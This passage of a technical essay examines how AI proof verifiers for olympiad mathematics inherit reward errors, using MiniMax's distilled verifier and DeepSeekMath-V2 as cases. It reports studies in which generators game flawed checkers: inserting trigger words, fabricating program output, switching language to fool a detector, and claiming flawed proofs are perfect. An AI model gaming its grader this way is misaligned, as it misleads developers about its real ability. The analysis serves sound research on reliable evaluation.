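Two strong judge models, not the distilled verifier, awarded these points. They applied rubrics by human experts, and the lower score counted, according to *USAMO 2026* and *IMO 2025*, two pages on LLM Stats, a site that tracks model scores. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues mention that on one USAMO problem one judge gave a 6 and the other a 7. They don't name the judges, so either could also have been part of the training grader. OpenAI's entry on the same 2025 IMO problems also scored 35. Three former medalists marked each of its proofs independently and had to reach a unanimous score, according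 to the announcement that Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

Chen and colleagues then had the selected proofs reviewed problem by problem. They call this an expert review but don't identify the reviewers or say how many there were. The comments on style suggest the reviewers were human, although the "expert judge" in the M2 audit was apparently a language model. The reviewers agreed with the scores and judged every proof that had received full marks to be complete and correct.

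"Correct" here has its usual olympiad meaning, which tolerates small slips. Part of the selected solution to IMO Problem 1 concerns six points arranged in a triangle, with three points along each edge. It includes the false claim that any three of these points in a straight line must lie on the sloping edge, when the vertical and horizontal edges also contain three each. Full marks are still reasonable, because the proof needs only the fact that no "sunny" line, as the problem defines it, passes through three of the points, and this is true since none of the edges is sunny.

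The reviewers also noticed that the solutions to IMO Problems 1, 4 and 5, which they considered fairly routine, relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the idea behind each problem. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training with the strict reward, since a generator that is penalized for anything doubtful will learn the most defensible way to argue. These solutions also took a long time to find, appearing in rounds 7, 10 and 7 respectively.

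Nine correct proofs out of nine is a good result, but the sample is small. If 28% of the proofs that the system selects and the contest judges mark as perfect were wrong, all nine would still be correct about one time in twenty. The nine had also survived revision, a tournament and the contest judges, so they are little evidence of how often the verifier alone accepts a wrong proof.

### What went wrong

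The one complete failure was IMO Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. M3's selected proof first rearranges the rows and columns to put the uncovered squares on the diagonal, on the false premise that this doesn't change the number of tiles needed. Rearranging columns can split a tile, and the diagonal arrangement needs far more tiles than the best one. M3's answer was 4048 tiles, but the correct answer is 2112. None of the candidates earned any points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the generator's limits rather than the search.

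On USAMO Problem 3, the selected proof got 6 points because one contest judge thought a step needed more justification.

USAMO Problem 2 reveals more about the verifier. A player starts with a row of powers of 2 and repeatedly replaces two neighboring numbers with a power of 2 larger than both. The question is whether she can always finish with a number less than four times the original sum. M3's selected proof gives a strategy for doing so, which is supposed to keep the total from exceeding a certain bound. But the crucial step is to infer x > z from x > y and y ≤ z, which doesn't follow. For example, 5 > 3 and 3 ≤ 10, but 5 is not greater than 10. The contest judges gave the proof 2 points.

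The pool contained a better proof, a round 8 rewrite worth 6 points, but the tournament chose the 2-point proof from round 1. With the better proof, M3 would have scored 40. Chen and colleagues say that the ranker chose the weaker proof for its style, and call this a known weakness of tournaments when the verifier's scores are close. If the scores for these two proofs were close, the verifier also did not distinguish a nearly complete proof from one whose main argument fails.

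The same problem also provides some indirect evidence in the verifier's favor. Two proofs with perfect scores would have stopped the search, and it was still running in round 8, so at most one of the 88 proofs already in the pool had a perfect score. By the contest judges' marks, all 88 were worth 2 points or less. On IMO Problem 6, the search apparently ran for all ten rounds, so at most one of the 104 worthless proofs in the pool before the last round had passed all four checks. A very lenient verifier would have stopped both searches early.

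The inference is only as reliable as the records, which contain contradictions. For USAMO Problem 6, the search stopped in round 4 according to the notes, but the selected proof is labeled "Round 7". If the verifier did have a reference solution, it could easily reject proofs that arrive at 4048.

### One standard for every part

Chen and colleagues see the common origin of the generator and verifier as an advantage. The generator learned to write proofs that satisfy the lowest-scoring judge, and the verifier learned to recognize those proofs. In their words, the two "therefore share a notion of ground truth", and any tool that uses the verifier as a critic will apply the same standard as the generator's reward.

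Distilling the verifier from the generator's reward has practical benefits. A verifier with a different standard might keep flagging things the generator was trained to treat as acceptable, such as citing a well-known theorem without proof. The search would then use its rounds on revisions that don't improve the mathematics. The repair model can also use the verifier's lists directly, because it was trained on lists of the same kind. And the verifier was trained on proofs from the generator it will judge, unlike the fine-tuned answer checker of Huang and colleagues, which was trained on another model's answers.

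Because the parts share a standard, they can also share its mistakes. Suppose all the judges tend to miss one kind of gap, such as an induction whose step fails for the smallest case. The generator gets full reward for proofs with this gap and writes more of them. The verifier's training data labels them "no errors", and the repair model learns from corrections that contain the gap. Two such proofs can get perfect scores and end the search, and the tournament then chooses between them. Using two judge models and a mode without a rubric makes this less likely when the reward is set, but no later stage applies a standard that would catch a gap the judges missed.

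The contest results make a severe version of this problem unlikely, at least for olympiad problems like these. If most of the final proofs were persuasive but unsound, as many of the M2 run's perfect-scoring proofs were, nine sound ones in a row would be very surprising. The USAMO results are the better evidence because the 2025 IMO problems had been public for almost a year when M3 came out.

The results can't separate the verifier's contribution from the generator's. According to the records, the first 32 candidates for each of four USAMO problems included a fully correct proof, so even a mediocre verifier might have ended up with a good one. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the distilled verifier against either its teacher or human graders. They also have no run that pairs the same generator with a verifier trained on other labels, which would show whether sharing a standard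 helps or hurts.

Human marks for the whole pool of candidates would be more informative than marks for the winners alone. *ProofVerifier* (2026), a separate project to train a verifier for natural-language proofs, tested selection on 18 competition problems with 48 candidates each, and human annotators labeled all 864 proofs. Similar labels for MaxProof's candidates would make it possible to count the wrong proofs that passed all four checks, including those that never reached the final. Since M3's weights are public, outsiders can measure its false accepts on any set of human-graded proofs. But measuring how often it rejects wrong proofs that its teachers had passed also requires the teachers' verdicts, which MiniMax has.

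## Why does imitation carry over a reward's systematic errors?

A verifier trained to predict a grader's scores learns the score the grader usually gives each kind of proof. The grader's random mistakes average out over the training data. But if the grader reliably overrates some kind of proof, the verifier learns to overrate it too. A short derivation makes this exact and shows where the argument could fail.

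### Bias and noise

Write R for the reward's score on a proof, and C for its correctness, which is 1 if the proof is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

R = C + b + e

Here b is the systematic error, the average of the reward minus C when the reward grades the same proof repeatedly. The random error e is the variation around that average, so its mean is zero for each proof. The systematic error is near 1 for a wrong proof that the reward reliably passes, near −1 for a correct proof that it reliably fails, and near 0 for a proof that it grades accurately.

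Suppose the verifier predicts a score g for this proof, and training minimizes the average squared difference between g and R. Because e averages to zero, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(R − g)²] = E[e²] + (C + b − g)²

The verifier cannot change E[e²]. The rest of the expected squared error is smallest when g = C + b, which is E[R | problem, proof], the expected reward for that proof. The best possible imitator therefore removes the random error e but keeps the systematic error b.

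Suppose a judge passes the flawed proof that n = 1 is the only n dividing 2ⁿ − 1 in nine readings out of ten. Then C = 0 and b = 0.9. The ideal imitator predicts 0.9, so with a pass threshold of 0.5 it passes this proof every time. For a wrong proof that the judge passes only one time in ten, the imitator predicts 0.1 and always rejects it. A distilled verifier can therefore be more accurate than a single reading by its teacher, but only because it removes the teacher's inconsistency.

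MiniMax trained its verifier with a matching reward instead of squared error, so this exact formula doesn't apply to it. But the output that scores highest under that reward still depends only on what the judge tends to write. In a related result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly the teacher's prediction with the random variation averaged out.

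Running one verifier many times has a similar effect. The average of k scores is C + b plus the average of k random errors. If those errors are independent, their average has 1/k the variance of a single error, but b is unchanged.

Requiring every run to pass is stricter than averaging. A wrong proof that passes a single run with probability p passes all k runs with probability pᵏ. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses 64 checks, so a wrong proof gets through about 0.1% of the time if p = 0.9, 53% if p = 0.99, and 94% if p = 0.999. The rule therefore stops nearly all mistakes that the verifier sometimes catches, but few of those it almost never catches.

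### A thousand proofs

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are correct. The reward accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 270 + 70 = 340 proofs, of which 79% are correct. A second verifier with the same acceptance rates then checks those 340.

How much it helps depends on whether it errs on the same proofs. Let f be the false-accept rate of each grader, and ρ the correlation between their verdicts on wrong proofs. For two yes-or-no variables that are each "yes" with probability f, the covariance is ρf(1 − f), so

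P(both accept | wrong) = f² + ρf(1 − f)

With f = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 38.5 of the 700 wrong proofs on average. The same formula with 0.9 in place of f gives the share of correct proofs that both accept.

| Second verifier | Correct proofs both accept | Wrong proofs both accept | Share correct | Reward's false accepts it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 243 | 7 | 97% | 90% |
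| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 256.5 | 38.5 | 87% | 45% |
| Exact copy (ρ = 1) | 270 | 70 | 79% | 0% |

All three verifiers have an accuracy of 90% over the full 1,000 proofs. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank them equally.

Suppose the generator now trains on the reward until the false-accept rate reaches 40%, but learns no mathematics. Of 1,000 new proofs, 300 are still correct. The reward accepts 270 of these and 280 of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate has risen from 34% to 55%, while the share of accepted proofs that are correct has fallen from 79% to 49%. An exact copy of the reward also accepts 55%. A developer who used the copy for evaluation would report a gain of 21 percentage points, and both graders would show that gain even though the generator had not improved.

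An independent verifier whose error rates had not changed would still accept 34% of all proofs, and the gap between 34% and 55% would be a warning. It would still be useful as a filter, although less so. Of the 550 proofs the reward accepts, it would pass 243 correct ones and 28 wrong ones, so 90% of the proofs it passed would be correct instead of 97%.

The jump from 10% to 40% is invented, but a rise of that size is plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, cites one in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's, so its false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. Nobody had trained either generator against that verifier.

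### The share of false accepts that the verifier rejects

The last column of the table is the decisive measure for a verifier that is supposed to check a reward:

D = P(verifier rejects | proof is wrong, reward accepts)

When the two graders have the same false-accept rate f, D = (1 − f)(1 − ρ). A verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect D, so D means little without the share of the reward's correct accepts that the verifier also accepts.

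Accuracy can be very misleading about D. Suppose a new verifier misjudges only 70 of the original 1,000 proofs, the 70 wrong ones that the reward accepted. Its accuracy is 93%, higher than the reward's 90%, but its D is zero. It accepts every proof that the reward accepted, so using it to recheck those proofs changes nothing.

The D a developer needs also depends on how far training has gone. In this example, the verifier keeps 90% of the reward's correct accepts. For 95% of the proofs that both the reward and the verifier accept to be correct, D must be about 82% before training and about 95% afterward.

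Measuring D requires a set of proofs that the reward accepted and a check, independent of the reward, of which ones are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends something close to this. It warns that a judge distilled from a single teacher inherits the teacher's biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and advises developers to test every distilled judge against independent human annotations. As the 93% example shows, an overall comparison with human labels can still hide a low D, so false accepts must be counted separately.

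### When a student outgrows its teacher

The derivation assumes an ideal imitator with unlimited data and the ability to represent any pattern. Real models have limited data and have already learned a good deal before training on the teacher's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, and the students almost always outperformed their teachers. If a distilled verifier could also outperform its teacher, it might reject proofs that its reward would accept.

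They measured this by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the performance of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered that much on 22 language benchmarks with a GPT-2-level teacher. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with almost no recovery from the weakest teachers. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the student learns which of several responses people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to verification, because the student learns to judge responses instead of producing them.

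A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix tests the split between b and e almost directly. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly. It did not do much better than the teacher. The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to give the same accuracy. The student did far better than these labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn. When the researchers added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features, the student removed the noise but kept the bias, recovering to about that teacher's accuracy before the flips.

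Another test made imitation trivial by adding the weak model's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The recovered share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

So the students in the main experiments did well partly because they were poor imitators. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. (This agreement rate, measured where the teacher is wrong, is close to 1 − D, but it also counts correct answers that the teacher rejected.) Longer training made the students better imitators. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small neural networks. With plentiful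 data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, and overtraining can then make it worse.

Theorists usually explain these gains by assuming the student has some advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: more capacity than the teacher, heavier or different regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple), and stopping training before the student has learned the teacher's errors. It then examines whether a student without any of these can still outperform its teacher.

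MiniMax's verifier is a poor candidate for this kind of gain because it trained on many verdicts from outside frontier models, which were probably better than it at checking proofs. A future generator that understands mathematics better than its teachers would be a better candidate, especially if its developers trained it only lightly on their verdicts. If it caught errors its teachers couldn't, it would be using its own knowledge of mathematics, which is evidence from outside the reward.

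Later work has recovered much more of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose and test ways of training a strong model on a weak one's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset in seven days, using a four-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter teacher. After five more days, the agents reached 97%. This is strong evidence that students don't have to inherit most of a teacher's errors.

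However, the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results "vanished in production". The agents also had access to an evaluation server. Computing the recovered share requires correct labels, so if the server returned that score, correct labels helped select the winning method. A developer whose only labels come from the reward can't select a method this way.

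### Which errors does a student inherit?

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the exception precise for students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels. In the main case, the student copies in full any part of the teacher's error that it can represent, and the rest disappears. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The results differ because the student can represent the teachers' largest error in only one of the two cases.

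This is discouraging for a proof verifier, because language models can represent most of the features that might mislead a language-model judge, such as a tidy layout or a confident "it can be shown". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds that a simple but undesirable rule may account for much of the feedback a model is trained to fit, which makes the model more likely to learn it. "Pass proofs that look complete" could be such a rule. Li and Cai's theorems don't cover the training of large neural networks, so this is an analogy, but other theory suggests the same conclusion. In a different linear model, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out a teacher's variance but is limited by whatever the teacher structurally lacks. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows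 correction.

Li and Cai prove that a developer cannot, in general, find out which case applies by training several students on several teachers and comparing them. Each teacher's label is the true answer plus that teacher's error, so adding some quantity h to the true answer and subtracting h from every teacher's error leaves all the labels unchanged. Disagreements between teachers therefore show how their errors differ, but give no information about an error they all share.

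Two different truths can fit exactly the same labels and the same trained students. In one example, a student trained on the first teacher has an average squared error 3 lower than the teacher's under one truth and 1 higher under the other. Even unlimited unlabeled data can't show which is true, so some clean labels are needed. The number depends on how much the teachers and students leave unresolved, and it can be small even for a student with a very large representation.

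### Why some noisy rewards do little harm

Several experiments have produced good generators even with a large share of the rewards deliberately corrupted, which is another reason to doubt that a reward's errors matter much. Perhaps a verifier can also learn from a reward that is often wrong.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the exact standard. They randomly selected groups of attempts at the same problem and inverted every test result in those groups. At inversion rates up to 20%, the average score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards, and at 30% it was within about 2 points, though the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a case with a higher noise rate, in which a Qwen model trained with the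 rewards for 40% of the questions flipped reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise.

This tolerance follows from how rewards weight each attempt in training. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every attempt's weight in the update. If this happens with probability p, the average weight is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, where A is the correct weight. At p = 0.2, the average update still has the right direction but is 60% as large.

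A similar rule holds when individual verdicts are wrong at random. Let f be the false-accept rate and m the false-reject rate. Then

E[R | C] = f + (1 − f − m) × C

Comparing attempts within a group removes the constant f, leaving the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − f − m. As long as J is positive, correct proofs receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average. In the worked example, J starts at 0.8 and is still 0.5 when the false-accept rate f reaches 40%.

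But this calculation assumes that every wrong proof has the same chance of passing. In the original equation, b then equals f for every wrong proof and −m for every correct one, so a generator gains nothing by switching from one wrong proof to another. An imitator of such a reward would predict 0.1 for every wrong proof and 0.9 for every correct one, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it would make no errors. Distilling a flawed reward could therefore produce something close to ground truth only when the reward's errors are purely random and the verifier can learn to distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones from the data.

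Real graders have persistent blind spots. Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments with random errors do not model these, because they drew new errors each time a problem came up. They also tried language models as graders, asking them to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% for the real tests. Each model grader's figure comes from a single run, and the two graders differed in accuracy as well as in the kinds of mistakes they made.

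Even random errors in the reward can hurt training. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. They also report that in another study, with a fixed training budget and different settings, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that success with noisy rewards depends largely on the model before reinforcement learning, especially on whether its written reasoning supports its answers.

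### Errors that a generator can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors by training generators to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can determine whether each answer is right. They built specific mistakes into the checker and tracked the true score throughout training.

Random errors and systematic false rejects mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case of false rejects, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Once they had found a way around the rule, correct answers could earn a reward, so both models could learn the arithmetic.

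Systematic false accepts did more lasting damage. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which almost every attempt earned the same reward and learning stalled. Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that a generator trained with an exact checker got 85.6% right, compared with 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

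The two words did different damage because they came with different habits. A generator that began with "Certainly!" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly. One that aimed for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average weight that attempts containing the trigger would get in the update if the grader were exact. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out on their own.

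The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Halving the range of acceptable near misses, so that the checker accepted them on only one side of the true value, reduced false accepts at the start. But the generators ended up worse, particularly OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed them to err in one direction.

These results also explain much of the apparent conflict in the literature over whether noise harms training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a generator can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. The studies that found noise tolerable had mostly used random flips. A study that described noisy data as destructive had used wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes. These lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Gupta and Joshi also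 caution that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks were mathematical.

In one repair, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with the exact one on every tenth step, which largely fixed the runs that had plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker on every other step. In most cases, though, the generator kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the flawed checker's false-accept rate still rose to 100%. A verifier that faithfully copied that checker would have accepted every answer, including the wrong ones, even though the generator was now quite good. A good generator therefore doesn't prove that the verifier trained alongside it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

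### What the reward's own record leaves open

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer cannot in general find false accepts from the training record alone, even with every proof, score and weight update. Suppose the reward accepts two proofs, and compare a case where both are correct with a case where the second is wrong. The reward gives the same scores in both cases, so training produces the same record, and any alarm computed from that record goes off equally often whether or not the second proof is wrong. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer false accepts without risking a loss of correct answers.

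The theorem applies to a distilled verifier to the extent that the verifier's knowledge comes from that record of verdicts. But it assumes that correctness could change while everything else stayed the same, which is not true in mathematics. A model that can work out that 7 divides 2²¹ − 1 can rule out the possibility that the flawed divisibility proof is sound, whatever reward the proof received. The theorem limits what a verifier can learn from the verdicts, so a verifier that catches its teacher's mistakes needs knowledge from another source.

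Moya and colleagues also examine how false accepts multiply. The larger their share of accepted answers, the more they contribute to the next update. In a small simulated task, correctness improved throughout when false accepts started at 10% of accepted answers, improved and then declined when they started at 30%, and declined from the beginning when they started at 50%. The acceptance rate rose in all three cases.

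They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When they obtained true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers and used them to correct the updates, the share of correct answers was 95.2%. The task was built to be exploitable, and the model had seen examples of the exploit beforehand, so these figures show only what can happen.

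A verifier's systematic errors can also do damage when nobody trains against it. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favors those with a large b, just as it favors correct ones. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrates this with short executable programs, scored by a simple learned verifier that looks only at which instructions they contain. As the number of candidates grew, the true score of the verifier's choice peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Selection by running the programs reached 0.83. With language models as judges, prompting a generator to be persuasive did not inflate the judge's scores, but searching through honest attempts turned up answers that the judge overrated by 0.53. A search like MaxProof, with up to 112 candidates per problem, also selects for its verifier's errors, though its verifier is much better.

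Reddy and Karmakar also trained a generator against a fixed learned reward model. The generator's score from the reward model rose while its true score, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. In a parallel run, they refitted the reward model during training, using true results for 10% of the outputs. The generator's final true score was six times as high as in the run with the fixed model. Refitting on the same number of labels from a language-model judge did not work as well.

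## What changes when the verifier learns from labels outside the reward?

MiniMax built a reward and then trained a verifier to copy it. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek first trained a verifier on scores that mathematicians had given to proofs, then used the verifier's scores as the generator's training reward. The verifier therefore learned from labels that did not come from a reward. The generator and verifier still share a standard, because the verifier supplies the reward, but people can correct that standard as long as they keep supplying labels.

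### Learning from expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from contests on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A general reasoning model wrote the candidate proofs. Its first attempts were short and error-prone, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Math experts then scored a random sample of the proofs 1, 0.5 or 0, using the rubric described earlier.

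The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis, and ends with a score. If the experts gave the proof s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided the answer has the required format. A verifier that gives full marks to a proof the experts scored 0 earns nothing, even if every language-model judge would have passed the proof. Most of the outside evidence enters here.

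Experts also make mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked 48 solutions to USAMO problems, all containing planted errors, on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within a point of each other 85% of the time. As the derivation in the previous section showed, random disagreement averages out over many training examples, but any leniency that all the experts share remains.

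### Invented faults

R_score depends only on the final score, so a verifier can earn full reward for a correct score with a made-up justification. For example, experts might give 0 to the flawed proof that n = 1 is the only n dividing 2ⁿ − 1, because the proof never deals with composite numbers. A verifier could also give it 0 but falsely claim that Fermat's little theorem fails for p = 2, and it would still get the full reward. A generator that tried to fix this imaginary fault would leave the real one in place.

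Other models have this problem too. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 expert-annotated proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts', so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or inadequate reasons.

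DeepSeek's solution was a meta-verifier. Experts scored the quality of the first verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and another model learned to predict those scores. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The verifier's reward then became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise.

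The experts' scores for the analyses also provide outside evidence, but the meta-verifier's instructions limit their use. It must give 0 if all the reported faults are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If an analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier must treat that as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. It can therefore prevent false rejects but not false accepts. Only R_score penalizes a missed fault, and its label must come from another source.

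The new reward discourages the verifier from reporting some minor faults. Suppose the verifier finds a possible gap that is real with probability p, and the proof deserves a score of 0.5 if the gap is real and 1 if it isn't. The expected reward for not reporting the gap is 1 − p/2. Under R_score alone, the expected reward for reporting it is p + (1 − p)/2, which is higher when p is above 1/2. With an accurate meta-verifier, an unfounded report gets no reward, so the expected reward for reporting falls to p, which is higher than for not reporting only when p is above 2/3. For a possible fatal error, the threshold is 1/2 with or without the meta-verifier.

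Kong and colleagues avoid this weakness by showing their meta-verifier an expert's annotation of the same proof, so it can also penalize missed faults. The meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The method requires an expert annotation for every proof used in training, and they had only about 2,000. Many of the annotated proofs were flawed, so they added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, had accepted as correct. Those two models accepted 29% and 27% of the invalid proofs among the 888 in the benchmark, so some of the repaired proofs may be wrong, and the verifier would learn to accept them.

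### The generator's reward

In DeepSeek's system, the verifier's score s for a proof is the main part of the generator's reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one answer tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the training. After each proof, the generator writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives itself a score s′. The full reward is

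R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

where R_score now compares the generator's score for its own proof with the verifier's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-analysis. If the format is right and any faults the generator reports are real, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
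| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator gets a higher reward for reporting its errors than for hiding them, and the highest reward for fixing them. NVIDIA later reused this reward design for its Nemotron models.

But the formula doesn't include an expert score. If the verifier passes a proof with a fatal error, a generator that rates the proof perfect gets a reward of 1.00, while one that finds the error and gives itself 0 gets 0.76. The generator's instructions include the line "If you cheat, we will know", but the reward can't penalize a false claim that the verifier accepts.

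### Labeling without experts

DeepSeek repeated the training in a cycle. In each iteration, the researchers trained the verifier, started the generator from the verifier's weights, and trained the generator on the verifier's scores. They then combined both skills in one model by rejection fine-tuning, sampling many outputs and training on those that passed a filter. The next verifier started from this combined model.

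Each new verifier also needs new labels, because a better generator writes proofs whose errors are harder to find. At first, experts supplied them, using several of the verifier's analyses per proof as a guide to possible faults. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier assesses it m times, and a majority vote decides whether it is valid.
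3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two iterations, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with expert judgments in quality checks but give no figures.

Automatic labeling can improve a verifier without new outside evidence, but it tends to correct the errors that the verifier makes inconsistently and reinforce those it makes almost every time. If a single analysis sometimes finds a fault, repeated analyses usually catch it, as with the 64 checks in the previous section. Most proofs with such a fault therefore get the right label, and the next verifier learns to find it more often. But if the analyses almost never find a fault, or the meta-verifier wrongly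 dismisses every report of it, proofs with that fault go into the training data labeled as correct, and the next verifier earns full reward for accepting them.

In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept some human checking in a similar process. Three language models together judged each proof five times, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. They grouped these by the source of the problem, the method of producing the proof, and the model that wrote it. People then checked samples from each group in three batches. If their agreement with the models fell below 75% in the first batch, 80% in the second or 90% in the third, the researchers discarded the whole group. This left 20,904 labeled proofs.

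Their largest verifier correctly judged 82.4% of human-labeled proofs of new problems, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that had supplied the labels, both scored about 75%, so a verifier trained on filtered labels can outperform some of the models that made them. The advantage over Gemini disappeared on a separate human-graded collection, where the verifier scored 81.3% and Gemini 82.7%. The sampling can remove a group in which the models are often wrong, but an error that affects only a few proofs in every group would survive because the final threshold allows 10% disagreement.

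### Who graded DeepSeek's results?

DeepSeek's own models judged some of its published results, and human experts judged others.

| Result | Judge | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the verifier's analyses | Meta-verifier | Rose from 0.85 to 0.96 |
| 91 in-house problems, without revision | Verifier, majority of 8 analyses | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Verifier, majority of 32 analyses | Scores rose as the generator revised its proofs |
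| 2025 IMO | Human experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad | Human experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate contest | Human experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Human experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's IMO gold system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |

In DeepSeek's figures, the meta-verifier's score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy at predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The rise is weak evidence of better analyses, because the verifier had been trained to raise that score.

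The comparison on the in-house problems favors DeepSeek's generator, which had trained on this family of verifiers while GPT-5 and Gemini had not. Its lead may partly reflect better mathematics and partly a better fit to the verifier. On the shortlist problems, the verifier also gave high scores to the proofs that the generator rated highest. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator can assess proof quality accurately. But the generator earned up to 24% of its reward for agreeing with the verifier, so the two would probably agree even where both were wrong.

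The contest results are much stronger. Experts judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, and each of those 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the generator usually identified the real faults in its own work. If two iterations without human labels had made the verifier as lenient as MiniMax's M2 judge, the experts should have found serious errors in many of these proofs.
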